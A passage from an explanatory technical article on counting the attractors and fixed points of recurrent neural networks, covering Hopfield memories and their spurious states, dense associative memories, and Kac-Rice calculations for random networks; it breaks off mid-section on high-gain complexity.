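# Counting the attractors of trained neural networks: methods, results and what the counts can predict

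## What is an attractor, and what would it mean to count them?

An attractor of a neural network is a pattern of activity, or a set of patterns, to which the network returns after any small disturbance. Attractors occur in recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves and so can keep running without new input. For more than four decades, neuroscientists have used attractors to explain how a brain circuit can hold a memory or a compass heading after the stimulus is gone. Counting a network's attractors means finding how many different patterns, or sets of patterns, it can settle into.

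### States, update rules and stability

The term "attractor" comes from the theory of dynamical systems. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules by which they change over time. In a neural network, the variables are the activities of the units. Their values at one instant make up the network's state, which is a point in a state space with one dimension per unit. As these activities change, the state of a 1,000-unit network traces a path through 1,000 dimensions.

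The update rule is either a discrete map or a differential equation. A discrete map, x[k+1] = G(x[k]), gives the next state from the current one, so the state changes in steps. A differential equation, dx/dt = F(x), gives the state's rate of change at each moment, so the state changes continuously. In both cases the connection weights are constants in the rule.

A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so G(x) = x for a map and F(x) = 0 for a differential equation. Whether the network returns to it after a small disturbance depends on how the rule acts on nearby states. To a first approximation, a small displacement δ from the fixed point obeys dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at that point. Its entry in row i and column j measures how strongly a change in unit j's activity affects the rate of change of unit i's activity.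 If all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts, every small displacement dies away and the fixed point is stable. A single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes it unstable. For a map, the Jacobian of G multiplies the displacement at each step, so stability requires every eigenvalue to have an absolute value below 1.

Many unstable fixed points are saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. A network does not stay at a saddle for long, but saddles still affect its behavior. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, point out that a saddle with one unstable direction can draw in trajectories from a large part of state space and then send them to two different attractors.

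Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state repeats forever. On a chaotic attractor, the state stays within a bounded region but never repeats itself, and two almost identical trajectories separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is their average rate of separation, and a positive value indicates chaos.

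Continuous attractors are stranger. They consist of fixed points packed into an unbroken line, ring or sheet, which suits them to storing a quantity such as an angle. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is a fixed point. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues −2 and 0. A push off the segment decays, while a push along it neither grows nor shrinks, so the network stays at the new state.

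### One unit, and then N of them

A single unit that feeds back on itself is enough to have more than one attractor. Take

dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x),

where the first term lets activity leak away and the second feeds it back with weight w, through an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott (2014), in *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units*, build larger networks out of this unit. Its fixed points solve x = w tanh(x). Since tanh(x) always lies closer to zero than x does, the only solution for w up to 1 is x = 0, and activity decays to zero from any start. The unit has one attractor.

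At w = 2 there are three solutions: 0 and about ±1.915. With a single unit, the Jacobian is one number, the slope −1 + w(1 − tanh²(x)). The slope is +1 at zero, so small displacements grow there, and about −0.83 at ±1.915, where they shrink. The unit therefore has three fixed points but only two attractors, and zero is the border between their basins.

A network of N such units with no connections between them has 3^N fixed points, because each unit can be at any of its three fixed points whatever the others do. The Jacobian is diagonal and its eigenvalues are the slopes of the individual units, so a single unit at zero contributes an eigenvalue of +1 and makes the whole state unstable. The attractors are therefore the 2^N states in which every unit is at +1.915 or −1.915. Ten units have 59,049 fixed points and 1,024 attractors. With a hundred units, fewer than three in every 10^18 fixed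 points are attractors, and a typical fixed point has about a third of its units at zero.

Physicists use "complexity" to mean the exponential rate at which the number of fixed points grows with the number of units. Here the complexity is ln 3, or about 1.10, while the number of attractors grows at the rate ln 2, or about 0.69. The difference matters because the standard tool for random networks is an integral, the Kac-Rice formula, whose basic form gives the expected number of all fixed points, not just attractors. Trained networks also have saddles. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to store three bits and found 26 fixed points, of which only 8 were attractors.

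Counting fixed points can also undercount attractors, because a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor may contain no fixed point. Some of these attractors are hard to find even when every fixed point is known. *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (2015) defines an attractor as hidden if every fixed point has a small neighbourhood that lies outside the attractor's basin. The usual search starts the system close to its fixed points, so it never reaches a hidden attractor.

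In *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026) built a trained network that has at least one attractor but no fixed points. The network is a ring of oscillators used as a reservoir, which means that training adjusts only the output weights. They rewrote the equation of the last oscillator so that it must keep turning whenever all the others stand still, which rules out fixed points whatever the training does. The network still reproduced a chaotic signal, and did so better than the two ordinary designs they compared it with.

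### What the number depends on

Even for a network with known weights, the number of attractors is undefined until we specify what input the network receives, how long it may take to settle, and which sets of states count as attractors.

The number of attractors depends on the network's input, which is the easiest factor to overlook. Without input, the curve −x + 2 tanh(x) for the single unit with w = 2 dips to −0.533 between the fixed points at −1.915 and 0. Adding a constant positive input b raises the whole curve by b. Once b exceeds 0.533, the dip no longer reaches zero, so those two fixed points have merged and vanished, and one attractor remains. Ten uncoupled units of this kind have 1,024 attractors without input, but only one when each unit receives a constant input above 0.533, even though the weights are unchanged.

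When a network's input varies over time, no state stays fixed, so attractors have to be counted differently. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) count the stable responses a network can have to the same input sequence and call that number the echo index. Their one-unit example has two attractors without input, at about ±0.17. Under a random input of amplitude 0.0006, it still has two stable responses. At amplitude 0.01, every starting state ends up following the same trajectory, which wanders back and forth between where the two attractors had been. In *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, Ashwin and Ceni (2023) find more generally that weak input preserves the input-free count and strong input reduces it to one. At intermediate strengths, the count depends on details such as how many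 times in a row an input value repeats.

Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Biological computations* for giving up on attractors as the basis of computation in living things. A cell's surroundings are always changing, which keeps changing the number and positions of its steady states, so they would rather study the transient paths between those states. The objection is strong for a system under continually changing stimulation, but weaker for the circuits that Khona and Fiete call effectively autonomous, where the input is steady and does not favour one attractor over another.

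The count can also depend on how long the simulation runs. When b is 0.54 in the single unit, just past the value at which the lower attractor disappears, a state that starts at −1.915 takes about 40 time units to rise above zero, compared with about 3 when b is 1, because it moves very slowly through the region where the fixed points used to be. Anyone who stopped the simulation after 20 time units would report an attractor that does not exist. A place where the state almost stops without being exactly fixed is called a slow point. Sussillo and Barak found a plane of slow points in a network that they had trained to average its last two inputs. Over a normal trial of about 30 seconds the plane looked like a continuous attractor, but in simulations of 1,000 seconds the state drifted along it.

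It is not always possible to wait until a network settles. Stern and colleagues connected their two-state units at random and found a regime in which stable fixed points exist, but the activity fluctuates chaotically before reaching one. These fluctuations last for a time that grows exponentially with the number of units, so nobody would ever see a large network of this kind reach an attractor. Noise, by contrast, can eventually drive a network out of an attractor. The attractor is then only a metastable state, a region that the network occupies for a long time and then leaves.

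The last choice is which definition of an attractor to use. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that mathematicians had not agreed on one. Under his own definition, the union of two attractors is also an attractor, so a sensible count must include only minimal attractors, which contain no smaller attractor. This works for the 2^N states above. It fails for a ring of fixed points, because any arc of the ring attracts a sizeable set of starting states, and so does any shorter arc inside it. One could fairly say that the ring has no minimal attractors, is one attractor, or holds infinitely many stable states.

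The ring also breaks up under small changes to the weights. Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a six-unit model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, whose fixed points form a closed ring. This left between 2 and 12 separate fixed points, alternately stable points and saddles, and so between one and six attractors. The number depended on the direction of the weight change but not, over a range, on its size. The state still moved slowly along a ring-shaped track, and the researchers prove that the average memory error grows no faster than the drift speed multiplied by time. Over short periods, networks with two and twelve fixed points can therefore both behave much like the ideal ring, which has infinitely many. The number of attractors alone doesn't show this similarity, so a useful count has to report slow points and continuous sets separately.

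### Two landscapes

People often picture attractors as valleys in a landscape. Discussions of training use the same picture for changes in the weights, but here the weights are fixed and the activity changes. The picture is exact for networks with symmetric weights, in which any two units influence each other equally. These networks have an energy function of the activities, the state always moves downhill on it, and the stable states are its minima. Networks with asymmetric weights generally have no such function, so "landscape" is a loose word for the layout of their basins.

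Training moves a network's weights through the loss landscape in search of a low point. Each point in this landscape is a complete set of weights, and its height is the network's error on its task. Physicists describe both landscapes in the same terms. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) matches the loss with energy and the weights with interacting particles, and lists sharp minima of the loss as "metastable" states. These minima are not attractors in the sense used here. The single unit with w = 2 is one point in its loss landscape but has two attractors in its state space, so the number of minima of a loss function gives no direct information about the number of attractors in any one of the networks found there.

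The two are linked, because changing the weights reshapes the state space. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes learning in recurrent networks as adjusting the weights until the state space has a suitable number and arrangement of attractors and basins. *Physical learning of power-efficient solutions* (2023) separates the two for machines such as self-adjusting electrical circuits, which minimise one function over their settings and another over their physical state.

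### Why count at all

One hope behind counting attractors is to describe compactly what a network can do. How short that description can be depends on how the attractors are arranged, which the count alone doesn't show. The eight attractors that Sussillo and Barak found correspond to the eight possible values of three bits, and together with the saddles between them they explain most of what that network does. Twenty uncoupled units with w = 2 have 1,048,576 attractors, but the description is still short because each unit is independently in one of two states.

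The other hope is that counting attractors will show whether a network has stable behaviours that testing has never triggered. Starting those twenty units from a thousand random states would reveal at most a thousand attractors, under 0.1% of the total. Zaman and colleagues note that a system with several attractors may switch without warning to an unknown one, and Ceni and colleagues suggest that inputs that change the number of stable responses could cause computing errors. Good performance gives little assurance that a network has no unexpected behaviours. Some of the ordinary reservoirs that Zaman and colleagues trained predicted the chaotic signal well but had fixed points that the original system lacks. In the case they examined, more training data moved the extra fixed point but did not remove it.

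If a reliable count of attractors were larger than the number of behaviours seen in testing, we would know that the tests had missed some, but not where they are or whether any input the network is likely to receive leads into their basins.

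## How many stable states does an associative memory have?

An associative memory is a network that restores damaged patterns. Its designer chooses the patterns to store and sets the weights so that each one becomes an attractor, which the network should settle into when it starts from a damaged copy. Hopfield (1982) introduced the standard model in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Associative memories are well suited to comparing the intended number of attractors with the true number, since the designer knows which ones the network is supposed to have. Symmetric weights make the comparison easier, because every attractor is then a local minimum of an energy function.

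### Why the network always settles

In the usual version of the model, each of N units has a state S_i of +1 or −1. The weights are symmetric (J_ij = J_ji), and no unit connects to itself. Unit i receives the input h_i = Σ_j J_ij S_j. The units update one at a time in random order, and each takes the sign of its input. The energy is

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} J_ij S_i S_j

Because the weights are symmetric, the terms that contain S_i add up to −S_i h_i, so changing unit i by ΔS_i changes the energy by ΔE = −ΔS_i h_i. A unit changes only when its sign disagrees with its input, so ΔS_i has the same sign as h_i and the energy falls. The energy can't fall forever, since there are only 2^N states. The network therefore can't cycle or behave chaotically, and must stop at a state where no single flip lowers the energy.

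This argument assumes that the units update one at a time. If two units joined by a positive weight start at +1 and −1 and update simultaneously, they swap values forever. In *Basins of Attraction to Multiple Fixed Points in Discrete-time Hysteresis Neural Networks* (2026), Arai, Nakamura and colleagues built 100,000 symmetric networks of 20 units that all update at once. With ordinary sign units, only 7.5% of these networks reached a fixed point from every starting state.

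### A memory with eight units

Hopfield set the weights with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. For ±1 units, J_ij is the number of stored patterns in which units i and j agree, minus the number in which they differ. (Physicists usually divide this by N, which doesn't move the minima.) Take three patterns on eight units:

| | Units 1–2 | Units 3–4 | Units 5–6 | Units 7–8 |
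|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + + | + + | + + | − − |
| Pattern B | + + | + + | − − | + + |
| Pattern C | + + | − − | + + | + + |

The two units in each column have a weight of 3 between them. Units 1 and 2 have a weight of +1 to each of the other six, and all remaining weights are −1. In pattern A, unit 1 receives 3 from its partner, 2 from each of the next two columns and −2 from the last, a total of +5. Every other unit receives an input of size 5 that matches its sign in the pattern, so pattern A is stable, with an energy of −20. Reversing all the signs leaves the energy unchanged, so the negative of pattern A is stable too. The same holds for B and C, which makes six wanted states.

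The state with all eight units at +1 is also stable, although it is not one of the stored patterns. Units 1 and 2 receive +9 there and the other six receive +1, so no unit changes sign. The state's energy is −12. Each unit in it takes the majority value of the three stored patterns, and reversing one or more of the patterns before taking the majority gives seven more stable states. None of the other 242 states is stable, so the network has 14 attractors, six of which were intended.

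### How many patterns fit

The three patterns above fit into eight units because any two of them agree on exactly half the units. Random patterns interfere more. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern contributes a signal of size 1 to each unit's input (after division by N), while the other patterns contribute random noise of size about √(P/N), where P is the number of patterns. Recall therefore depends on the load, P/N. Hopfield estimated from simulations that recall breaks down at a load of about 0.15.

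Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated a limit of 0.138 patterns per unit for very large networks. Just below this limit, the stable state nearest to a stored pattern differs from the pattern in about 1.5% of the units. Recall without errors requires fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns in a network of N units. A network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns with a few errors each, or about 72 without errors. The calculation uses the replica method, a physics technique that is not mathematically rigorous, but mathematicians have since proved parts of the result.

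Below the limit there are 2P wanted states, counting the negatives, though even this number depends on what counts as a single state. Amit and colleagues expected that, without noise, each wanted state would consist of many separate minima that differ only in which few units are wrong.

### Mixtures of stored patterns

The all-plus state in the eight-unit network is a mixture, a common kind of spurious state. In a three-pattern mixture, each unit takes the majority value among three stored patterns, each used either as stored or with every sign reversed. In a large network, the mixture matches each of these three signed patterns at about three-quarters of the units. Ten patterns contain 120 triples, and each triple allows eight choices of sign, so there are 960 three-pattern mixtures, compared with 20 wanted states. Amit and colleagues found that these mixtures are stable only at loads below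 about 0.03, so a network with ten patterns needs more than about 330 units for them to be stable.

Votes among an even number of patterns can tie, and *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* shows that equal mixtures are minima only when the number of patterns is odd. In a large enough network, votes among five, seven or nine of the ten patterns add 28,544 states. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) proves that such mixtures are energy minima, along with others in which the patterns have unequal influence. In one unequal kind, each unit takes the value shared by two patterns where they agree, and the majority value of three other patterns where they don't. Ten patterns allow 80,640 mixtures of this kind. Gayrard conjectures that, for a fixed number of patterns in a very large network, the patterns and their mixtures are the only minima.

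Despite their number, mixtures do relatively little harm to recall. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its negative, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% reached stable states with no obvious meaning. In a large network, recall is more reliable from a damaged pattern than from a random state. Random damage leaves a substantial overlap with the original but only a chance overlap, of order 1/√N, with every other pattern. According to *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026), the probability of starting in a mixture's basin therefore approaches zero as N grows.

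Noise in the updates can remove the mixtures while leaving the memories in place. For a fixed number of patterns in a very large network, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) gives a critical temperature, or noise level, below which the 2P wanted states exist. Mixtures become stable only below 0.46 times that temperature.

Whether mixtures are stable also depends on the type of unit. In *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, Roudi and Treves (2003) found that mixtures are almost never stable when a unit's output is zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. Mixtures also disappear when each unit is a vector that can point in many directions. *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025) reports simulations of such a network in which activity that started at a three-pattern mixture always moved to one of the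 three patterns.

### Counting every minimum

Some minima resemble none of the stored patterns. Checking all 2^N states for them is impossible in a large network, so physicists calculate averages over random networks instead. Their methods come from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths and signs. The standard model of a spin glass, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, is mathematically a symmetric network with independent random weights. Physicists often call its local minima "metastable states", as does *Maximally-stable Local Optima in Random Graphs and Spin Glasses* (2023), without implying that noise will eventually drive the network out of them.

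In 1980, Tanaka and Edwards, and separately Bray and Moore, calculated that the average number of minima grows as exp(0.199N). Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues (2017) proved this growth rate in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian*. They fix one state and consider how flipping each unit would change the energy. The state is a minimum if none of the N changes is negative. Each change is a sum of random weights, so it is positive with probability ½. If the changes were independent, all N would be positive with probability 2^−N, and the 2^N states would contain one minimum on average.

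The energy changes from flipping units i and j have a correlation of 1/(N − 1), because both include the weight J_ij with the same sign. Each correlation is tiny, but together they multiply the expected number of minima by about exp(0.199N). For N = 100, that is roughly 400 million minima among 10^30 states, up to a constant factor that the growth rate doesn't determine. Most of these minima are fairly shallow, with about two-thirds of the energy depth of the lowest state.

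The result extends beyond two-state units. *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the associative memory to graded units, whose activity is continuous. Gayrard notes that the minima of this version coincide with those of the two-state version when the activation curve is very steep. Marcus and Westervelt later applied Bray and Moore's method to random symmetric networks of graded units and also found exponential growth, as *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* recounts.

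A Hebbian network resembles a random network more closely as the load rises, because each weight is then a sum of many random terms. Amit and colleagues found that at loads above 0.051, states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy than the memories. The memories remain stable up to a load of 0.138, so a network can still recall patterns well when its deepest minima are not memories.

In 1986 Gardner calculated an upper bound on the number of minima at each distance from a stored pattern. At loads below 0.113, the bound implies that the minima form two groups with an empty band between them. One group lies close to the pattern, and the other is centred on states that differ from it in half their units, as expected by chance.

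The extra minima remain even when the stored patterns don't overlap. *The number of metastable states in the generalized random orthogonal model* finds exponentially many minima for exactly orthogonal patterns, more than in the corresponding Hopfield network with random patterns. But if all the stored patterns are the same, there are only two minima, the pattern and its negative.

### Dense associative memories

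Hopfield's energy depends only on the current state's overlap m_μ with each stored pattern μ, which is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for an unrelated state. Apart from a constant, the energy is −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ². Dense associative memories replace the square with a higher power k, and a related "modern" version uses an exponential. With a higher power, a perfectly matching pattern still contributes 1 to a unit's input, but each unrelated pattern contributes only about N^(−(k−1)/2), with a random sign. The total noise therefore stays small until the number of patterns P approaches N^(k−1), rather than N as in Hopfield's model. With an exponential, P can grow exponentially with N.

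Under Gayrard's large-network conditions, a network with k = 3 and N = 1,000 can store about 24,000 patterns without error, compared with 72 for the classical network. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, attributes the improvement to weaker interference between memories, which also makes spurious states less of an obstacle to recall.

Gayrard proved that spurious mixtures of patterns remain minima in dense networks, at loads only a constant factor lower than those for the patterns themselves. With k = 3 the signs no longer matter, because reversing a state also reverses its energy, so ten patterns give 10 wanted states and 120 three-pattern mixtures. Dense networks are built to store far more than ten patterns, and the number of spurious states grows much faster than the number of memories. A thousand patterns contain 166 million triples. If Gayrard's conditions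 already hold at N = 1,000, a cubic network of that size can have all those mixtures as minima, about 166,000 for every stored pattern.

In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, the higher-order networks have an additional attractor that has no overlap with any memory, so they need a lower temperature, meaning less noise, to avoid settling there. When they recall the right pattern, they usually do so faster and with fewer errors than the classical network.

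Some spurious states are useful. When many stored patterns are variants of one another, the network can develop an attractor that represents the whole group, which *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) calls a prototype state. Pham sees a similar benefit in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise and can be described by an energy function. Pham trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle. With two training points, the model memorised them. With nine, new low-energy attractors appeared where there was no training point, and with 1,000, the low-energy states formed a continuous ring. Pham interprets the new attractors as the start of generalisation.

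### Stored patterns that are not stable

When the weights are not symmetric, a pattern can be a fixed point without being an attractor. Cohen and Lengyel (2025) studied this case in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*. "Dense" here means that every unit is active in every pattern, and is unrelated to dense associative memories. The firing rates r follow τ dr/dt = −r + h(Wr), where h is the activation function. They chose the smallest weights W that make every pattern a fixed point. These weights are generally asymmetric, so no energy function guarantees stability, and they examined the Jacobian at each pattern instead.

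In theory, weights that make every pattern a fixed point exist for any load below 1, or almost as many patterns as units. But the patterns tend to become unstable together at about the same lower, critical load, because the eigenvalues of their Jacobians occupy nearly the same region. As the load α rises, the edge of that region moves towards positive values through a term proportional to √(α/(1−α)), and the patterns lose stability when it crosses zero. The capacity for fixed points is 1 for any dense patterns, whereas the critical load for stability depends on the activation function and on how much the firing rates vary.

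With some activation functions, stored patterns can't be stable at any load. Suppose a unit's output is its input raised to the power n, with no noise or threshold. Raising every firing rate in a stored pattern by 1% then raises the outputs by about n%. If n is above 1, the disturbance grows, so no stored pattern can be stable. Cohen and Lengyel found substantial stability only for n near 1. Their theory covers only the patterns the designer stored, not any other attractors the network has.

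### Intended and actual attractors

A designer who counts stored patterns can also be wrong about which states are stable. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far above capacity, none of them was stable, although the energy argument guarantees that a symmetric network has stable states. This can happen even when the total is correct. Arai and colleagues describe a 20-unit network with four stored patterns and four fixed points. One fixed point is a stored pattern, another differs from a stored pattern by one unit, and the other two are exact or approximate negatives of these. The other two stored patterns have no corresponding fixed point.

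Testing recall would reveal the missing patterns but not most of the extra attractors. If someone stored ten patterns in a large Hopfield network and tested it with randomly damaged copies of the patterns and their negatives, the network would almost always settle into one of the 20 intended states. Gayrard's theorems guarantee more than 100,000 minima, including these 20, once the network is large enough.

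## How are the fixed points of a random network counted?

Most recurrent networks have asymmetric weights, so unlike associative memories, they have no energy function. Their fixed points are the solutions of N nonlinear equations, one per unit, and in a large network nobody can list them all. Physicists instead calculate the average number of solutions over networks whose weights come from the same random distribution. They use the Kac-Rice formula, which grew out of Mark Kac and Stephen Rice's work in the 1940s on the zeros of random functions.

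### Zeros of a function of one variable

The number of zeros of a function f(x) is

number of zeros = ∫ δ(f(x)) |f′(x)| dx

The delta function δ is an infinitely narrow spike at zero with an area of 1. We can see why the integral counts zeros by replacing the spike with a box of small width a and height 1/a. Near a zero where f has slope s, f stays inside the box over a stretch of x of length a/|s|, so the area under the box is 1/|s|. Multiplying by the factor |f′(x)|, which is |s| near the zero, makes each zero add 1 to the integral.

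For the single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), the slope is +1 at the fixed point x = 0 and −0.83 at the other two. The integral with the slope factor is 3, the number of fixed points, but without that factor it would be 1 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.4.

Without the absolute value, the zero with a rising slope would count as +1 and the two with falling slopes as −1 each, for a total of −1. Any continuous function that is positive far to the left and negative far to the right would give the same total, however many times it crosses zero.

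If f is random, averaging both sides gives the Kac-Rice formula:

E[number of zeros] = ∫ p(f(x) = 0) · E[ |f′(x)| given f(x) = 0 ] dx

The first factor is the probability density of f(x) at zero. The second is the average steepness of the random functions that vanish at x. Both depend only on the statistics of f at one point, so there is no need to solve f(x) = 0 for any particular f.

Kac used this approach for polynomials whose coefficients are independent standard Gaussian numbers. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025), a doctoral thesis on such counts, gives a later refinement of his answer, in which the average number of real roots for degree N is close to (2/π) ln N + 0.626. A random polynomial of degree 100 has 100 complex roots, of which about 3.6 are real on average.

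### N equations at once

In a network, x is a list of N activities and the velocity F(x) is a list of N numbers. The slope becomes the Jacobian, and the absolute slope becomes the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant, which is the factor by which F stretches small volumes. The formula is otherwise the same:

E[number of fixed points] = ∫ p(F(x) = 0) · E[ |det F′(x)| given F(x) = 0 ] dx

This method assumes that the fixed points are isolated. On a line or ring of fixed points, the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero, while the delta function's contribution is infinite. The integral then gives no meaningful count, so the method can't handle continuous attractors.

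The standard test case is a model that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers introduced in 1988:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j)

The weights J_ij are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance g²/N, where g is the gain. The origin, where every activity is zero, is always a fixed point. The others come in pairs, because reversing the sign of every activity at a fixed point gives another fixed point.

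For any chosen state x, the velocity of unit i is −x_i plus a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers. It is therefore Gaussian itself, with mean −x_i and variance

κ(x) = (g²/N) Σ_j tanh²(x_j)

Different units have independent incoming weights, so their velocities are independent. The first factor in the integral is the probability density for all N velocities to be zero, which is (2πκ)^(−N/2) exp(−Σ_i x_i²/2κ). Computing the second factor requires the determinant of a large random matrix.

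### What random-matrix theory adds

The Jacobian at x is −I + JD, where I is the identity matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at the N activities. At the origin these slopes are all 1, so the Jacobian is J − I.

By the circular law, the eigenvalues of J spread evenly over a disc of radius g in the complex plane when N is large. Because tanh is never steeper than 1, the eigenvalues of JD lie in a disc of radius at most g. If g is below 1, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian JD − I therefore has a negative real part at every x. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (Wainrib and Touboul, 2012) concludes from this that the origin is the only fixed point in this case. The signed count of fixed points leads to the same conclusion, because it always has absolute value 1 here: tanh is bounded, and the velocity far from the origin points back inwards.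 If every Jacobian is stable, all fixed points count with the same sign, so there can be only one.

Once g exceeds 1, part of the disc crosses into the unstable region, and the average number of fixed points grows exponentially with N. To find the growth rate, or complexity, we need the size of the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. At the origin,

(1/N) ln |det(J − I)| = average of ln |λ − 1| over the eigenvalues λ of J

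Eigenvalues at a distance r from the centre of the disc form a circle. The average of ln |λ − 1| over that circle is 0 if r is below 1 and ln r if r is above 1. Only the part of the disc beyond radius 1 contributes, and adding up its circles gives

(1/g²) ∫ 2r ln r dr from 1 to g = ln g + ½(1/g² − 1)

Just above g = 1 this is approximately (g − 1)².

### Two answers to the same question

Wainrib and Touboul took this expression as the complexity of the whole network near onset (g slightly above 1). They argued that all fixed points then lie very close to the origin, so they evaluated the integrand there and replaced the integral by the average of |det(J − I)|. The result seemed to explain how chaos arises in these networks, since the Lyapunov exponent also grows as (g − 1)² near onset. The exponent and their formula also both grow as ln g at large g, although they had derived the formula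 only for g close to 1. Wainrib and Touboul conjectured a deep link between the number of fixed points and the strength of chaos.

As further support, they simulated a particle moving among k randomly placed hills on a plane, each with an unstable fixed point. The Lyapunov exponent rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of fixed points.

Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, found far fewer fixed points. Near the onset of chaos, the complexity they calculated is (2/3)⁴(g − 1)³, which is third order in g − 1 instead of second. The journal version is *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025).

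They kept both factors of the integral and let both vary with x. For the determinant, they rewrote it as an integral over an auxiliary vector, averaged over the weights and evaluated the result for large N. If s_i is g times the slope of tanh at unit i, the determinant grows at the rate

ζ(x) = −z/2 + (1/2N) Σ_i ln(1 + z s_i²)

where z solves 1 = (1/N) Σ_i s_i²/(1 + z s_i²). At the origin every s_i equals g, so z = 1 − 1/g² and ζ = ln g + ½(1/g² − 1). This is exactly Wainrib and Touboul's expression, so the two calculations agree about the determinant at the origin. The disagreement comes from what happens away from it.

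### Where the derivations part

Write ε for g − 1 and q for the average of x_i² over the units, which measures how far a state is from the origin. For small ε and q, expanding the formulas of Stubenrauch and colleagues gives two contributions to the growth rate:

- The determinant contributes +(ε − q)².
- The probability density of zero velocity, added up over all typical states with the same q, contributes −(ε − q)².

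The negative term reflects how unlikely the weights are to produce inputs of the size a fixed point requires. At a fixed point every unit's activity equals its input, so the average squared activity q must equal the average squared input. In a random network the average squared input is usually close to κ, which is about q(1 + 2ε − 2q). With typical weights, the two match only at q = ε. For any other value of q, the weights must produce unusually large or small inputs, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with N.

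The two second-order terms cancel for every q, leaving a third-order term, (4/3)q²(ε − q). This term is largest at q = 2ε/3, where it equals (2/3)⁴ε³, the result of Stubenrauch and colleagues.

Wainrib and Touboul's (g − 1)² is the first contribution evaluated at q = 0, and it omits the second. They treated the change in the determinant between the origin and the fixed points as a small correction, but even a small change in the rate per unit is multiplied by N in the exponent. They also left out the delta function's weight, which is the entire negative term.

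For a network of 1,000 units at g = 1.1, the full formula gives a growth rate of 0.0085 per unit, or about e^8.5 ≈ 5,000 fixed points. The third-order formula gives 0.0002 per unit, or about e^0.2. At the most common distance from the origin, the determinant contributes about +1.1 to the exponent and the density about −1.1, which leaves only the 0.2. The value e^0.2 ≈ 1.2 means that exponential growth has hardly begun at this size. It is not a literal count, because the calculation ignores factors that grow more slowly than exponentially. By the third-order formula, the exponent would reach 8.5 at about 43,000 units.

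Wainrib and Touboul's expression is correct for a different model. Ipsen and Forrester (2018), in *Kac-Rice fixed point analysis for single- and multi-layered complex systems*, studied random maps whose statistics are the same everywhere in state space. The variance of the input therefore does not depend on x, and the zero-velocity density is an ordinary Gaussian curve that integrates to exactly 1. The determinant's statistics are also the same everywhere, so the average number of fixed points is exactly the average of |det(J − I)|. In the tanh network, by contrast, the variance depends on x because the inputs shrink to zero as the state approaches the origin.

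The two models give different counts even for a single unit. For a random map with a typical slope of 5, Ipsen and Forrester's theorem gives 4.07 fixed points on average, because the map can cross the line y = x many times. A tanh unit has three fixed points if its weight onto itself exceeds 1, and only one otherwise. If that weight is Gaussian with standard deviation 5, the average is 1.84.

### A search by computer

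Stubenrauch and colleagues also looked for fixed points directly. They fixed the weights of a network, usually with 100 units, and ran a root-finding algorithm from between 1.5 and 10 billion random starting states. The algorithm minimises the speed of the activity, so it can also stop at slow points that are not fixed points. To exclude these, they kept only results with speeds below 10⁻⁶, and then removed duplicates. New fixed points became rarer as the search went on, and the researchers used the rate of decline to estimate the total number.

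The estimates agreed with their own curve and differed clearly from Wainrib and Touboul's. However, a network of 100 units has very few fixed points close to g = 1, so the search can't test the third-order law there, and the main evidence for that law is the calculation. At high gain there are too many fixed points to find them all, and the algorithm tends to find those near the origin first.

### High gain, other units and chaos

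As g rises, the complexity levels off at

−1/π + ln[1 + e^(1/π) erf(1/√π)] ≈ 0.264

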